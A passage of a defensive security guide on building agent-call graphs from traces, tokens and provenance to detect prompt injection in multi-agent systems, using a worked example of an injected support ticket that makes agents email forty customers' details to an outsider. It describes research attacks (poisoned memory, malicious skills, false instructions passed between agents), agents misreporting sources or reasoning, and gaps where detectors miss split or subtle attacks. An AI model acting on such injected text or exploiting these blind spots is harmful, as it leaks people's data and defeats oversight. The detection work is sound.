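Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain, so a company could comply without recording the source of each argument.

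These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an EU amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that sends refund letters is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is.

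The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. This non-binding joint guidance advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to "establish ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents. According to Doolpa's summary, *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), it also recommends monitoring agents' actions in the same SIEM as those of human users. In the refund example, an analyst could then see Maria's sign-ins alongside the calls that the agents made in her name.

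## Joining the records into one call graph

Putting agents' calls and employees' sign-ins in one SIEM does not show which of them belong together. For Maria's refund, the SIEM may hold a dozen lines from the agents' runtime, the four business systems and the authorisation server, mixed with lines from every other task that ran that afternoon. Building the agent-call graph from them takes six steps:

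1. Normalise the records' field names and times.
2. Join the records that share a correlation identifier, a value that the software carries through every call of a task.
3. Where the identifier is missing, fall back on the credential and the time.
4. Add delegation edges from the tokens and the authorisation server's log.
5. Add data-flow edges by finding where the values in each call came from.
6. Mark every edge that the SOC had to infer as inferred.

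Agents add some work to the first step. The runtime, a gateway and the called API may each record the same call, and unless the SIEM merges the three records, the graph will show three calls instead of one. Small clock errors can also reverse the order of calls. The customer database logged c2 at 14:02:11 and the email service logged c5 at 14:02:41. If the email service's clock had been 40 seconds slow, it would have logged c5 at 14:02:01, and the email would appear to precede the read. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that an MCP tool can report a failure inside a response that counts as successful, so a log of the outer response alone would record the failed call as a success.

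### How trace context passes from call to call

The usual correlation identifier is a trace identifier, in the format defined by W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. A program that calls another adds a header like this one to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-7be1c04f9a2d4e6388f05b1d2c9a6e34-5f20d91ab3c84e07-01
```

The four parts are the version, the trace identifier, an identifier for the caller's own operation, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the operation. The program that receives the request keeps the trace identifier, gives its own operation a new identifier (a span identifier), and puts that one in the header of any further calls it makes. In the refund example, with shortened identifiers, the records would contain these values:

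| Operation | Trace | Span | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's request | 7be1 | s0 | none |
| c1, read ticket | 7be1 | s1 | s0 |
| c2, read customer record | 7be1 | s2 | s0 |
| c3, hand over to document agent | 7be1 | s3 | s0 |
| c4, read template | 7be1 | s4 | s3 |
| c5, send email | 7be1 | s5 | s3 |

A search for 7be1 finds the whole task, and the parent column gives the call edges but no data-flow edges. The email at c5 has c3 as its parent, and nothing in the table connects it to c1, even in the harmful version.

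Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts trace fields in the message itself, in a block called "_meta", because its messages can travel between two programs on one computer without web headers. It reserves the names "traceparent", "tracestate" for details specific to a tracing product, and "baggage" for other values that should follow the request. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, would reserve the same names. A collector that reads only web headers will miss these fields.

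*Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, the open-source project for running software across many servers, includes an example trace in which a gateway refuses an agent's call to a tool that deletes customer data. The gateway's record has the same trace identifier as the agent's and lists the agent's tool call as its parent, so an analyst can connect the refusal to the model's request. The proposal also puts the user's and the agent's identifiers in the baggage. These identifiers help analysts join records but are weaker evidence of identity than a signed token, because a compromised agent could write any name in the baggage.

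### Where trace context breaks

Standardising field names does not ensure that software uses them. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, says that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client and server produce separate traces by default and that developers have to pass the context between them. *Server Context*, a guide to MCP's Ruby development kit, says that the kit delivers the trace fields unchanged but that developers must connect them to a tracing system.

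**At a SaaS boundary**, the company can send its trace identifier, but the vendor decides whether to record it and whether to show it to customers. The email vendor's response at c5 contains a message number, which the vendor's own log probably contains too. If the agent's runtime saves that number, the SOC can use it to join the two logs. Sampling causes further gaps. If four systems each keep a random tenth of their traces, all four will keep traces of the same task for only one task in 10,000. W3C suggests that each system follow the caller's recording flag, which would raise this to one in ten. The section on investigating an agent covers tracing across organisations.

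Trace context is often lost **between agents**, when one hands a task to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which each of five agents writes its own log, so following a request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent, an open protocol for delegating tasks, and the researchers say that passing trace context over it would link the logs directly. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) adds that agent frameworks log in different formats and may not record which agent communicated with which, so analysts may have to infer this.

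**Queued work** can lose its trace context even though the task continues. Suppose the document agent puts the refund letter in a queue and another program sends it an hour later. If the queue entry contains only the letter, the email starts a new trace with no parent. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on a large video platform built from conventional services. In July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services (59%) had at least one such break. Nothing fails when the context is lost, so ordinary tests do not catch it.

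Attaching every call without a parent to the nearest task would be a mistake. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 such calls and found that only 15.6% had lost their context. More than half (53.3%) either did not come from a user's request or were deliberately separate from it, and most of the rest reflected configuration problems. Copying the context into every queue is also unsafe. If a program sends fifty letters from fifty tasks in one batch, the batch has fifty parents, and copying one task's context would attribute all fifty letters to that task. Repairing 240 calls cut their rate of breaks from 90% to 5%, so an organisation that builds its own agents can fix many of these breaks at the source.

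**Stored memory** can link one task to another. An agent might save a note on Monday that a customer wants letters sent to a new address, then use it for a different request on Thursday. Monday's trace will have ended normally by then, so the SOC can connect the two tasks only if the memory store logs the note's name with each write and read. This matters even without an attacker, because an agent that serves several users from shared memory can apply one user's material to another's request (*Auditable Agents*, 2026).

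### Falling back on credential and time

When the trace identifier is missing, the SOC can look for records with the same credential at about the same time. This works for a quiet account and fails quickly on a busy one. Suppose that twenty tasks share one service account, that each reads a customer record every 30 seconds, and that the email service logs an email with no trace identifier. The number of reads in the preceding minute that could belong to the same task is:

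candidates = tasks × window / interval = 20 × 60 / 30 = 40

A random choice among them would be right once in forty times. Choosing the latest read might be no better. The account makes a read every 1.5 seconds on average, and a model may well take longer than that to write a letter. More information narrows the choice:

| What the SOC can use | Candidate reads |
|---|---|
| Shared account, preceding minute | 40 |
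| Shared account, preceding 10 seconds | about 7 |
| A separate credential for each task, preceding minute | 2 |
| Shared account, and the read returned the recipient's address | usually 1 |

The shorter window would exclude the correct read in Maria's task, which happened 30 seconds before the email. Separate credentials help far more. Matching on the address works well for a normal letter. In the harmful refund, none of the reads returned the recipient's address, so the search finds no candidates, which is a reason to investigate.

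Errors accumulate along a chain. Maria's five calls need four joins to put them in order. If each join is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%. For the chain to be right 90% of the time, each join would need to be right 97.4% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a busy minute makes every join harder. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chain could be right from 60% to 90% of the time.

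On servers the company controls, the operating system can provide better evidence than timing. *Nahida* (2023) describes a tool that follows requests by watching which thread (a strand of work within a program) started which. It tracked requests with at least 93.6% accuracy in two test applications without changes to their code. DeepFlow, another tool in the same test, failed to connect parent requests to their children. Both test applications were conventional services, and tracking threads cannot follow a request onto a vendor's machines.

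### Adding delegation edges

A trace shows the calls between agents but not whose authority they were made under. The SOC takes the delegation edges from the token's "sub" and "act" values. If the log holds only a credential identifier, the SOC takes them from the authorisation server's log instead. If the log names only a shared account, the SOC should not add Maria to the chain just because her request started the trace.

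Analysts can also check the trace and the token against each other. A trace header carries no signature, so an attacker who controls an agent can copy the identifier of someone else's task. If the trace belongs to Maria's request but the token names another employee, one of them is wrong. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes logging methods that, for similar reasons, attach delegation and authorisation details to each action.

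Some evidence may survive even when these fields are lost. *Auditable Agents* treats missing or detached logs as normal when several organisations run the agents. It describes signals in the text that an auditor can check against a registry to identify which agent wrote each part of a joint document. The method does not recover which agents communicated, so it cannot supply the missing edges in the call graph.

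### Finding data-flow edges

If the runtime recorded the source of an argument, the SOC can copy the data-flow edge from that record. Otherwise, it can look for exact matches between later arguments and earlier results, or their hashes. A shared storage key can also link two calls when one writes a note to memory and a later one reads it under the same name. A recorded source is the strongest evidence, followed by a shared key and then an exact match. The weakest evidence is that the earlier result was in the prompt.

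A match is stronger when the value is rarer. An email address may appear in two or three results in a day, while a refund of €25 may appear in hundreds. Even a rare value can have two sources. If an honest customer types her own address into her complaint, the address at c5 matches both the ticket and the customer record. The SOC should keep both edges, because the match with the customer record distinguishes her letter from the harmful one.

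These methods have no published error rate. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds dependency graphs from agents' chronological logs, notes that no benchmarks with known correct answers exist for provenance quality. The 90% in the calculation above is therefore an assumption. A company can measure its own rate by deleting the trace identifiers from a sample of complete records, rejoining the records by the fallback method, and counting how many joins match the originals.

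Each edge in the finished graph should include the evidence for it. Part of the graph for the harmful refund might look like this, if the email service logs the token's names but no trace identifier:

| Edge | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent → customer database (c2) | Same trace identifier in both logs | recorded |
| Maria → support agent → document agent | Names in the token at c5 | recorded |
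| Document agent → email service (c5) | Credential and time, one candidate | inferred |
| Ticket → email service (recipient) | Exact match, no other source | inferred |
| Customer database → email service (text) | In the prompt; the model reworded it | inferred, weak |

The marks let the SOC set how strong an edge must be for each detection rule. A rule that blocks emails might require recorded edges or exact matches, while a rule that only adds a task to a review list could accept weak ones. An investigator who opens the case months later can also see from the marks that the SOC inferred the path to the email service rather than observing it directly.

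### Measuring how close an attack is to an action

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) tested what these extra edges add in long tasks. An agent might read a malicious document, save a note about it, take twenty unrelated actions and then use the note in an email. The document and the email are far apart in the log, but only the note separates them in the call graph.

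The researchers built two graphs from each run. The sequence graph connects each event only to the next one. The influence graph keeps those edges and adds more under four rules:

1. Connect a write to stored state with a later read of the same state.
2. Connect a result that returns an identifier, such as a note number, with a later call that the log links to the same identifier.
3. Connect tool calls that the model requested together with the message that requested them.
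4. Connect each tool call with its result.

They then counted the steps on the shortest path from the malicious text to a sensitive action in each graph. In their example run of 26 events, the email came 16 steps after the malicious text in the sequence graph and 5 in the influence graph.

The main test used 15 user tasks, 6 injections and 4 models in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. Its 360 runs produced 454 pairs of an injection and a sensitive action. The path between them was shorter in the influence graph for 96.9% of the pairs, by a median of 9 steps. Much of the difference came from the fourth rule, which is debatable because a call and its result could be counted as one event. Without that rule, 91.0% of the pairs still had a shorter path, but the median difference fell to 3 steps. In a set of banking tasks, which were much shorter and had no saved notes, only 33.8%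 of 231 pairs had a shorter path, again without the fourth rule.

These figures show that counting steps overstates how far an attack is from its effect, but not that the connected text caused the action. The sequence edges join every event to every later one, so a path exists in every run and only its length is informative. After controls for sequence distance, type of attack and model, the length difference was not significantly associated with attack success (p = 0.088). Every pair from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a shorter path in the influence graph, but none of the attacks on that model succeeded.

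Hossain and Haldar also simulated a gate that blocks a sensitive action when untrusted text is within a set number of steps of it. They compared the two graphs on 201 attack decisions and 73 harmless ones from two older OpenAI models. The table gives the decisions that the gate blocked when using the influence graph but not when using the sequence graph.

| Block within | Extra attacks blocked | Extra harmless actions blocked |
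|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 5 (2%) | 0 |
| 5 steps | 23 (11%) | 3 (4%) |
| 8 steps | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) |
| 10 steps | 71 (35%) | 34 (47%) |

The gain at two steps could be chance (p = 0.0625), and at ten steps the gate adds a larger share of harmless actions than of attacks. Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to block a call. The results are also limited because both sets of tasks ran on the same logging software, which recorded the sources the rules needed. The rules compare recorded identifiers and do not search free text, so they would probably miss the edge from the ticket's complaint to the email in the refund example unless the runtime had listed the ticket as a source.

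### Agent-BOM

The agent-call graph shows what happened during a task, but an investigator may also need to know which components made up the agent at the time. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that combines the two. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program.

Agent-BOM has two layers. The static layer contains what exists before a task starts, such as the model, the standing instructions, the tools, add-on skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains the inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results of one task. Edges can connect nodes within a layer, between layers (for example, linking an action to the tool it invokes) or between agents. Nodes and edges also include security details, such as whether a source is trusted and whether the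 user confirmed an action.

The researchers designed the graph around six audit questions. The answers here are for the harmful refund:

| Audit question | Harmful refund |
|---|---|
| Where did the risk enter? | The complaint text in ticket 4417 |
| How did it develop during the task? | It became a list of forty customers and a recipient |
| Did it persist? | Only if an agent saved it to memory |
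| Did it spread to other agents? | Yes, to the document agent at c3 |
| Why did the agent take the dangerous action? | Probably because of the injected instructions |
| What harm did it do? | Forty customers' details left the company |

Li and colleagues then judged how well existing types of records answer the six questions. A rating of "partly" means an analyst would still have to infer a good deal or combine sources.

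| Kind of record | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of software or AI components | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Logs | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Traces and monitoring platforms | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| General or workflow provenance | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Provenance of reasoning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Provenance for specific attacks | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent-BOM | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence of quality, because the same researchers chose the questions, designed Agent-BOM to answer them and gave the scores. The other rows are more useful, and support the view that traces contain part of the answer to every question but need additional edges to complete it. The section on writing detections covers Agent-Sentry, an example of provenance for specific attacks.

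An investigation in Agent-BOM is a query with four stages. For the refund, it would go like this:

1. **Find an entry point.** The query selects the email at c5 because its recipient is not in the customer database.
2. **Trace backward.** The recipient's address leads to the complaint text at c1.
3. **Trace forward.** The email service accepted the message, which contained forty customers' details.
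4. **Judge the path.** The source was untrusted, nobody confirmed the action, and data left the company, so the path meets the conditions for a violation.

The researchers built Agent-BOM into OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and reproduced four attacks. In the first, a deletion command disguised as a maintenance rule entered the agent's long-term memory, and the agent later retrieved it and deleted its workspace. In the second, an add-on that was supposed to report the weather read private files and sent them to an outside address. In the third, an altered message between cooperating agents changed one agent's role and then spread to another. In the fourth, a malicious agent passed on a false instruction that emails needed no confirmation, and a second agent saved it as a user's preference and later sent an email without asking. In each case, the queries recovered the path from the source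 to the harm.

These cases are a real test of the data format because they show that the graph can represent attacks that cross sessions, tools and agents, but they don't show how the queries would perform in a SOC. Li and colleagues did not run a measured load of harmless tasks, so we don't know how many harmless paths the queries would also match. For example, an agent that properly acts on a customer's email also lets outside text influence an action. Four successes also give little information about how many attacks the queries would miss. Even if the four were a random sample of attacks, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 40% to 100%. The researchers also assume that the collection software is complete and secure, and they acknowledge that coarse logs would leave gaps in the graph.

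### Provenance graphs in host intrusion detection

Both graphs build on earlier work on single computers. Security researchers have long used the operating system's audit log to trace an intrusion back to its source, and both papers cite *Backtracking Intrusions* (Samuel King and Peter Chen, 2003). In a host provenance graph, the nodes are processes, files and network connections, and the edges are timestamped events, such as a process reading a file. Agent-BOM traces backward and forward in the same way, with prompts and tools in place of files and processes.

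Researchers report near-perfect detection for host systems, but few organisations have adopted them, according to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an industrial survey in which the effort of interpreting the output was a main obstacle. A typical system gives analysts a score or a set of suspicious nodes, and they still have to work out what happened.

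Language models can write the explanation, but it may be false. Zheng and colleagues examined published reports from OCR-APT, a system that uses a model to interpret suspicious parts of host graphs. The reports described routine monitoring commands as reconnaissance and a backup script as an attempt to gain higher privileges. In one data set, OCR-APT assigned only 3 of 16 known signs of attack to the correct stage. Zheng and colleagues improved on this by giving the model a baseline of normal activity on the monitored systems. A SOC that uses a model to summarise agent-call graphs should expect similar mistakes, especially if the summary doesn't show which edges were inferred.

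The kernel can record that a process read ten files and then sent a message, but not which of the files determined the message's content. Agents make this old problem worse because the prompt may hold everything the model has read since the task began, so any of it could have influenced each step.

### Why recorded reasoning is weak evidence of cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they request a tool call, and Agent-BOM gives this text its own nodes. The text can seem to settle which input mattered, for example if the support agent wrote "the ticket asks me to send these records to the address below".

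The recorded reasoning is still an output of the model under investigation, so it can leave out an input that affected the call or give a plausible reason that played no part. The injected paragraph could also include an instruction to describe the export as a routine check, and the log would then contain an innocent explanation in the agent's own words. Li and colleagues do not claim that Agent-BOM proves each reasoning step correct. Recorded reasoning may point an analyst to a ticket or note worth examining, but the graph should mark any edge based only on that reasoning as inferred.

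An experiment gives better evidence. Dang and colleagues replay requests to a service and compare the result with an idle period to learn which calls the requests cause. A SOC could investigate the harmful refund similarly by rerunning the agent on the saved inputs, using simulated tools, both with and without the injected paragraph. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, one run of each kind would prove little. If the agent requested the forty records in 18 of 20 runs with the paragraph and in none of 20 without it, the SOC would have good reason to think the paragraph caused the requests. The SOC can run this test only if the company kept the full prompt, the exact model version and the original tool results.

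## Writing detections for chains of permitted calls

More detailed records allow more specific detections. With only the customer database's log, the SOC can write rules about single calls. Task identifiers let it count calls across a whole task, and data-flow edges let it check where an email address came from. The detections below are ordered by how much data they need, starting with the least. Each targets the harmful refund, in which a ticket makes the agents look up forty customers and email their details to an outside address.

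### Rules on calls and their order

The simplest rule looks at one call:

```
for each read_customer call by support-agent:
    if records_returned > 10:
        alert
```

This catches the harmful refund because call c2 returns forty records, but it misses an agent that reads those records one at a time. It also flags harmless work, such as a manager's request for a report on forty late refunds.

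If the logs share a task identifier, the SOC can count over the whole task instead:

```
for each "close ticket" task:
    customers = distinct customers in all read_customer results
    if count(customers) > 10:
        alert
```

This rule catches the forty records however the agent reads them, and does not alert when the agent fetches one record several times. The manager's report has a different task type, so it does not trigger the rule. The application has to set that type when the task starts, because an injected instruction could change a type that the model chose. A ticket from a travel agency about a dozen of its clients would cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants only one customer's details would stay far below any workable threshold.

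A sequence rule uses the order of the calls:

```
for each task:
    if read_ticket, then read_customer, then send_email to an outside address:
        alert
```

Reading private data and then sending something outside is a classic sign of theft, but the agents also do this for every refund letter, so a rule that matches this sequence flags the letters as well as thefts. Sequence rules work better when the job never requires the sequence they match. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, possibly to remove the traces. Even that sequence can be harmless, for example when a user asks the agent to forward invoices to an accountant and clear the inbox.

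### Rules and baselines on where a value came from

With data-flow edges, the SOC can write a rule on a path in the graph:

```
for each send_email call by document-agent:
    sources = earlier places in the task where the recipient's address appears
    if sources includes neither the customer database nor the user's request:
        alert
```

This rule catches the harmful refund even if the attacker targets only one victim. It does not flag an honest customer who types her own address into her complaint, because the address is also in her record. Because the rule lists acceptable sources rather than suspicious ones, it also fires when the model has rewritten the address and the search finds no source for it.

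The rule would raise a false alarm when a customer asks the company to send the letter to her accountant. The company may want Maria to confirm such a change anyway, so this false alarm does little harm. A more serious weakness is that the rule would miss an attacker who has already changed the email address in a customer's record, since the address then comes from the database.

The SOC can also learn the acceptable sources from past tasks instead of listing them:

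```
profile = every (agent, task type, tool, argument, source) in 30 days of reviewed tasks
for each argument of each call:
    if its (agent, task type, tool, argument, source) is not in profile:
        alert
```

Ordinary baselines work poorly for agents, whose hours and volumes vary so much. The source of a given argument should vary less, since nearly every refund letter goes to the address on record. A baseline of argument sources catches c5 if no reviewed letter took its recipient from a ticket, and c2 if the customer number has always come from the ticket's account field. It also flags harmless changes, such as a new template store.

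One genuine letter to an accountant during the 30 days would add the ticket text to the profile as an accepted source, and the baseline would then miss the attack. To prevent this, the SOC can have the baseline accept only sources that supplied a minimum share of past values, say 1%. The baseline would then keep flagging letters to accountants, including genuine ones.

The table compares these detections on six tasks, under the assumptions that the manager reads the report on screen and that the reviewed tasks include such reports but no letters to accountants.

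| Detection | Normal letter | Attack, forty records in one call | Attack, forty separate calls | Attack, one victim | Manager's report | Letter to accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | no alert | alert | no alert | no alert | alert | no alert |
| Threshold per task | no alert | alert | alert | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Sequence | alert | alert | alert | alert | no alert | alert |
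| Path in the graph | no alert | alert | alert | alert | no alert | alert |
| Baseline of sources | no alert | alert | alert | alert | no alert | alert |

### Trained classifiers

A classifier combines many weak signs into one score:

```
features = [customers read, calls so far, share of arguments from outside text, ...]
p = model(features)          # trained on tasks labelled harmless or harmful
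if p >= 0.66:
    alert
else if p >= 0.33:
    send to a reviewer
```

Whether the classifier catches the harmful refund depends on its training examples. If most large reads among them were attacks, it would probably flag the manager's report too. Training also requires labelled attacks, which few companies have, so researchers generate them in test environments.

### How Agent-Sentry checks a call

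Agent-Sentry combines a classifier with a check on sources, and decides whether to allow each action before the agent takes it. It divides tools into three groups. Trusted retrievals read data the company controls, such as the customer database. Untrusted retrievals read text outsiders can write, such as tickets. Actions change something or send something out. Agent-Sentry checks only actions, so in the harmful refund it would let the agent read the forty records at c2, then decide at c5 whether to allow the call.

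For each run, it builds a provenance graph whose nodes are the user's prompt and the tool calls. Each edge runs from the source of a value to the call that uses it, and is labelled with the argument's name. Each argument also has a label showing whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value.

The agent supplies this information itself, in source and derivation fields that Agent-Sentry adds to every tool's definition and removes before the tool runs. Because the agent may report a false source, the system also searches for the value in the text of earlier untrusted retrievals. If the document agent reported that the recipient's address came from Maria, this search would find the address in the ticket.

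One measure taken from the graph is untrusted hop depth, the longest unbroken chain of untrusted retrievals that led to an argument:

depth of an argument = the largest value among its sources, where

- a trusted retrieval or the user's prompt counts as 0
- an untrusted retrieval counts as 1 + the largest depth among that retrieval's own arguments

For the recipient of c5, the calculation is:

| Version | Source of the recipient's address | Depth |
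|---|---|---|
| Harmless | c2, customer database (trusted) | 0 |
| Harmful | c1, ticket (untrusted); its ticket number came from Maria's request, which has depth 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the sign of an injection that has passed through several sources. The harmful refund would reach a depth of two if the ticket sent the agent to a web page and the page supplied the address. A depth of one is weaker evidence, because the letter to the accountant also has a depth of one. One of Agent-Sentry's detectors compares the depth with the highest in past harmless runs, so it would flag the harmful refund only if none of those runs had reached a depth of one.

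The count stops at the first trusted source, so when two agents share a task, the runtime has to preserve the original source through the hand-over. If the document agent instead recorded the hand-over, c3, as the source of the address, and the system did not classify c3 as an untrusted retrieval, the depth would be 0 in both versions.

Agent-Sentry decides in up to three layers:

1. A structural check allows the action, blocks it or marks it ambiguous. In one version, this is a classifier called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and uses 17 features of the graph. The other version uses 11 hand-written detectors, with rules that combine their results.
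2. For ambiguous actions, an allowlist approves recipients, account numbers and similar values if they appeared in earlier harmless runs and came from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges what remains. It receives the user's prompt, the proposed call, the reported sources and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

In the harmful refund, the third layer could justifiably block the email because the address appears inside an instruction that Maria never gave. It could wrongly block the letter to the accountant for a similar reason, since the customer's message is also an instruction. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can also make the opposite error, because it will not reliably catch a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number.

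### How well Agent-Sentry performed

The researchers replayed recorded runs from seven kinds of agent, including banking, travel and coding agents. Their own collection, Agent-Sentry Bench, has 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful injections. They also used 126 harmless and 544 attacked runs from two existing test environments, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Runs | First layer | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
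|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry Bench, held-out tasks | XGBoost | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench, held-out tasks | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-out runs | XGBoost | 91.2% | 30.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-out runs | Rules | 93.2% | 12.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted and tested on the same runs | Rules | 94.3% | 4.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the results in the last row. The researchers chose that set-up to match rival systems whose policies cover the whole benchmark, but it does not show how the rules handle new work. The held-out results are a better guide to that, and their false positive rates are much higher.

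The XGBoost version had few harmless examples to learn from in the older environments. The researchers also blame prompts common there, such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", which leave the recipient to a file that an outsider may have written. Legitimate recipients then come from untrusted text, just as an attacker's would. A support agent told to "sort out this ticket" also has to take details from untrusted text, so its false positive rate may be closer to the higher figures. Even on Agent-Sentry Bench, the XGBoost version blocked 8.2% of harmless runs by coding agents, which often take values from issue reports.

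The language model alone can provide most of the system's accuracy if its prompt is carefully tuned. With a tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and 2.0% of harmless runs on Agent-Sentry Bench, compared with 75.5% and 18.0% with an untuned prompt. The first two layers make the system less dependent on that prompt and much faster. The XGBoost version called the language model for 3.1% of decisions and added about 0.07 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the language model checked every action.

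Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the attacks across three different wordings, which supports checking sources instead of phrases. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the test did not include an attacker who knew the rules and tried to satisfy them.

### What tool-call traffic reveals

A SOC that cannot change the agent can still collect its tool calls at a gateway. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests how well an outside observer can detect attacks from these calls. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, covering 80 tasks and 34 tools. The attacks changed the arguments of calls, the results that tools returned, or both.

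Zavrak represented each session as a graph of tool calls, with edges for order and data flow. He compared two sets of features. The metadata set held the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The content set held embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the arguments and the response.

He trained three kinds of graph neural network, which let each call's features influence those of its neighbours, and five models that ignored the edges. The table shows three of the eight models. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

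| Model and features | AUROC | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (GraphSAGE), metadata | 0.640 | – | – |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE), content | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| XGBoost, content | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest, content | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |

Metadata alone was therefore not enough to detect these attacks, which mostly changed the contents of the calls rather than the choice of tools. Similarly, in the refund example, an analyst with a log of only tool names, times and sizes might notice the forty records but could not tell that the recipient was wrong.

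XGBoost did better without the edges, so they added little. This is weak evidence against call graphs in general, because Zavrak's data-flow edges were crude. His program skipped responses of more than 1,000 characters. For shorter ones, it compared only the first 50 characters and the first five words with the arguments of later calls, so it would usually miss an address at the end of a long complaint.

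Detection was worst for the attacks that most resemble the change at c5. When only a call's arguments had changed, the GraphSAGE model found 21 of 57 attacked sessions (37%), compared with 87% when both arguments and results had changed. Replacing one address with another barely changes the meaning of the text, so the embedding barely changes. The injected paragraph in the ticket might make the attack easier to detect, but the program embedded only the first 512 characters of each text, so it would miss the paragraph if it came later.

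The high scores may also depend on the data. Eight models produced the harmless sessions and one model produced all the attacks, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that model's writing style. On ATBench, a second data set with more varied tools and attacks, XGBoost found 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions.

Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after all its tool calls have finished, so in the harmful refund, the email would already have been sent. He says the method suits audits and investigations, and leaves detection during a session to future work.

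### Harm spread over several sessions

An outsider could also open forty tickets, each asking for one customer's details. Every task would then read a single record, and no threshold per task would fire. The path rule would still catch each email, but if the SOC lacks data-flow edges, it can compare tasks instead:

```
for each outside address, over the past 30 days:
    customers = distinct customers whose details the agents sent there
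    if count(customers) > 3:
        alert
```

This rule would also flag an accountant or lawyer who acts for several customers. It must track events over a longer period than the other rules, and it fails if the attacker uses a different address for each ticket.

Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, tested a more general way to join sessions. They based their attacks on 24 published campaigns and ran each as a series of separate requests in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Their detector builds a graph in which each node is a tool call or its result. Five kinds of edge connect events:

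- a call and its result
- consecutive events in a session
- events in the same session
- events that mention the same file path, web address, host name or network address
- events with nearly identical arguments

Only the last two can link different sessions. The detector gives less weight to resources that many events share, since a common temporary folder would otherwise connect unrelated work. It groups linked events into chains and gives each chain the score of its highest-scoring event. For the forty tickets, a SOC would need to add email recipients to the list of shared resources.

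Mehta and colleagues compared seven classifiers by F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of malicious events found with the share of flagged events that were malicious. Overall scores ranged from 0.878 to 0.956, and the graph networks did better than the simpler models. For a campaign with very few events, the best model's F1 was only 0.063. Its accuracy there was 94.7%, and since nearly all the test events were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of them.

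These features were metadata, such as tool names, byte counts and whether calls failed, which seems to contradict Zavrak's finding. One possible explanation is that these attacks used hacking tools in unusual combinations, whereas the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly kept to the normal tools. The harmless logs may also have made the attacks easier to detect. A language model wrote those logs without doing the work they describe, and the researchers acknowledge that the logs may differ from the malicious ones in unmeasured ways.

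The test also allowed variants of one campaign to appear in both the training and test data. Zavrak found that with a similar overlap, where training and test sessions shared tasks, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. FragBench therefore gives better evidence that a SOC can recognise known campaigns across sessions than that it can find new ones.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways to use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the detector. In the first, the model judges each session separately. In the second, it reads every message from all sessions at once. In the third, it reads only a buffer of at most 50 fragments that a ranking program scores as most significant.

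The benchmark has two sets of 26 attacks. In 12 of the attacks in the harder set, the separate judge considered no single session a violation by itself. Both sets use the same 28 harmless cases. Half are ordinary, and the other half, such as a long run of routine approvals, are designed to resemble attacks.

| Design | Attacks found, easier set | Attacks found, harder set | Ordinary cases flagged | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
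|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
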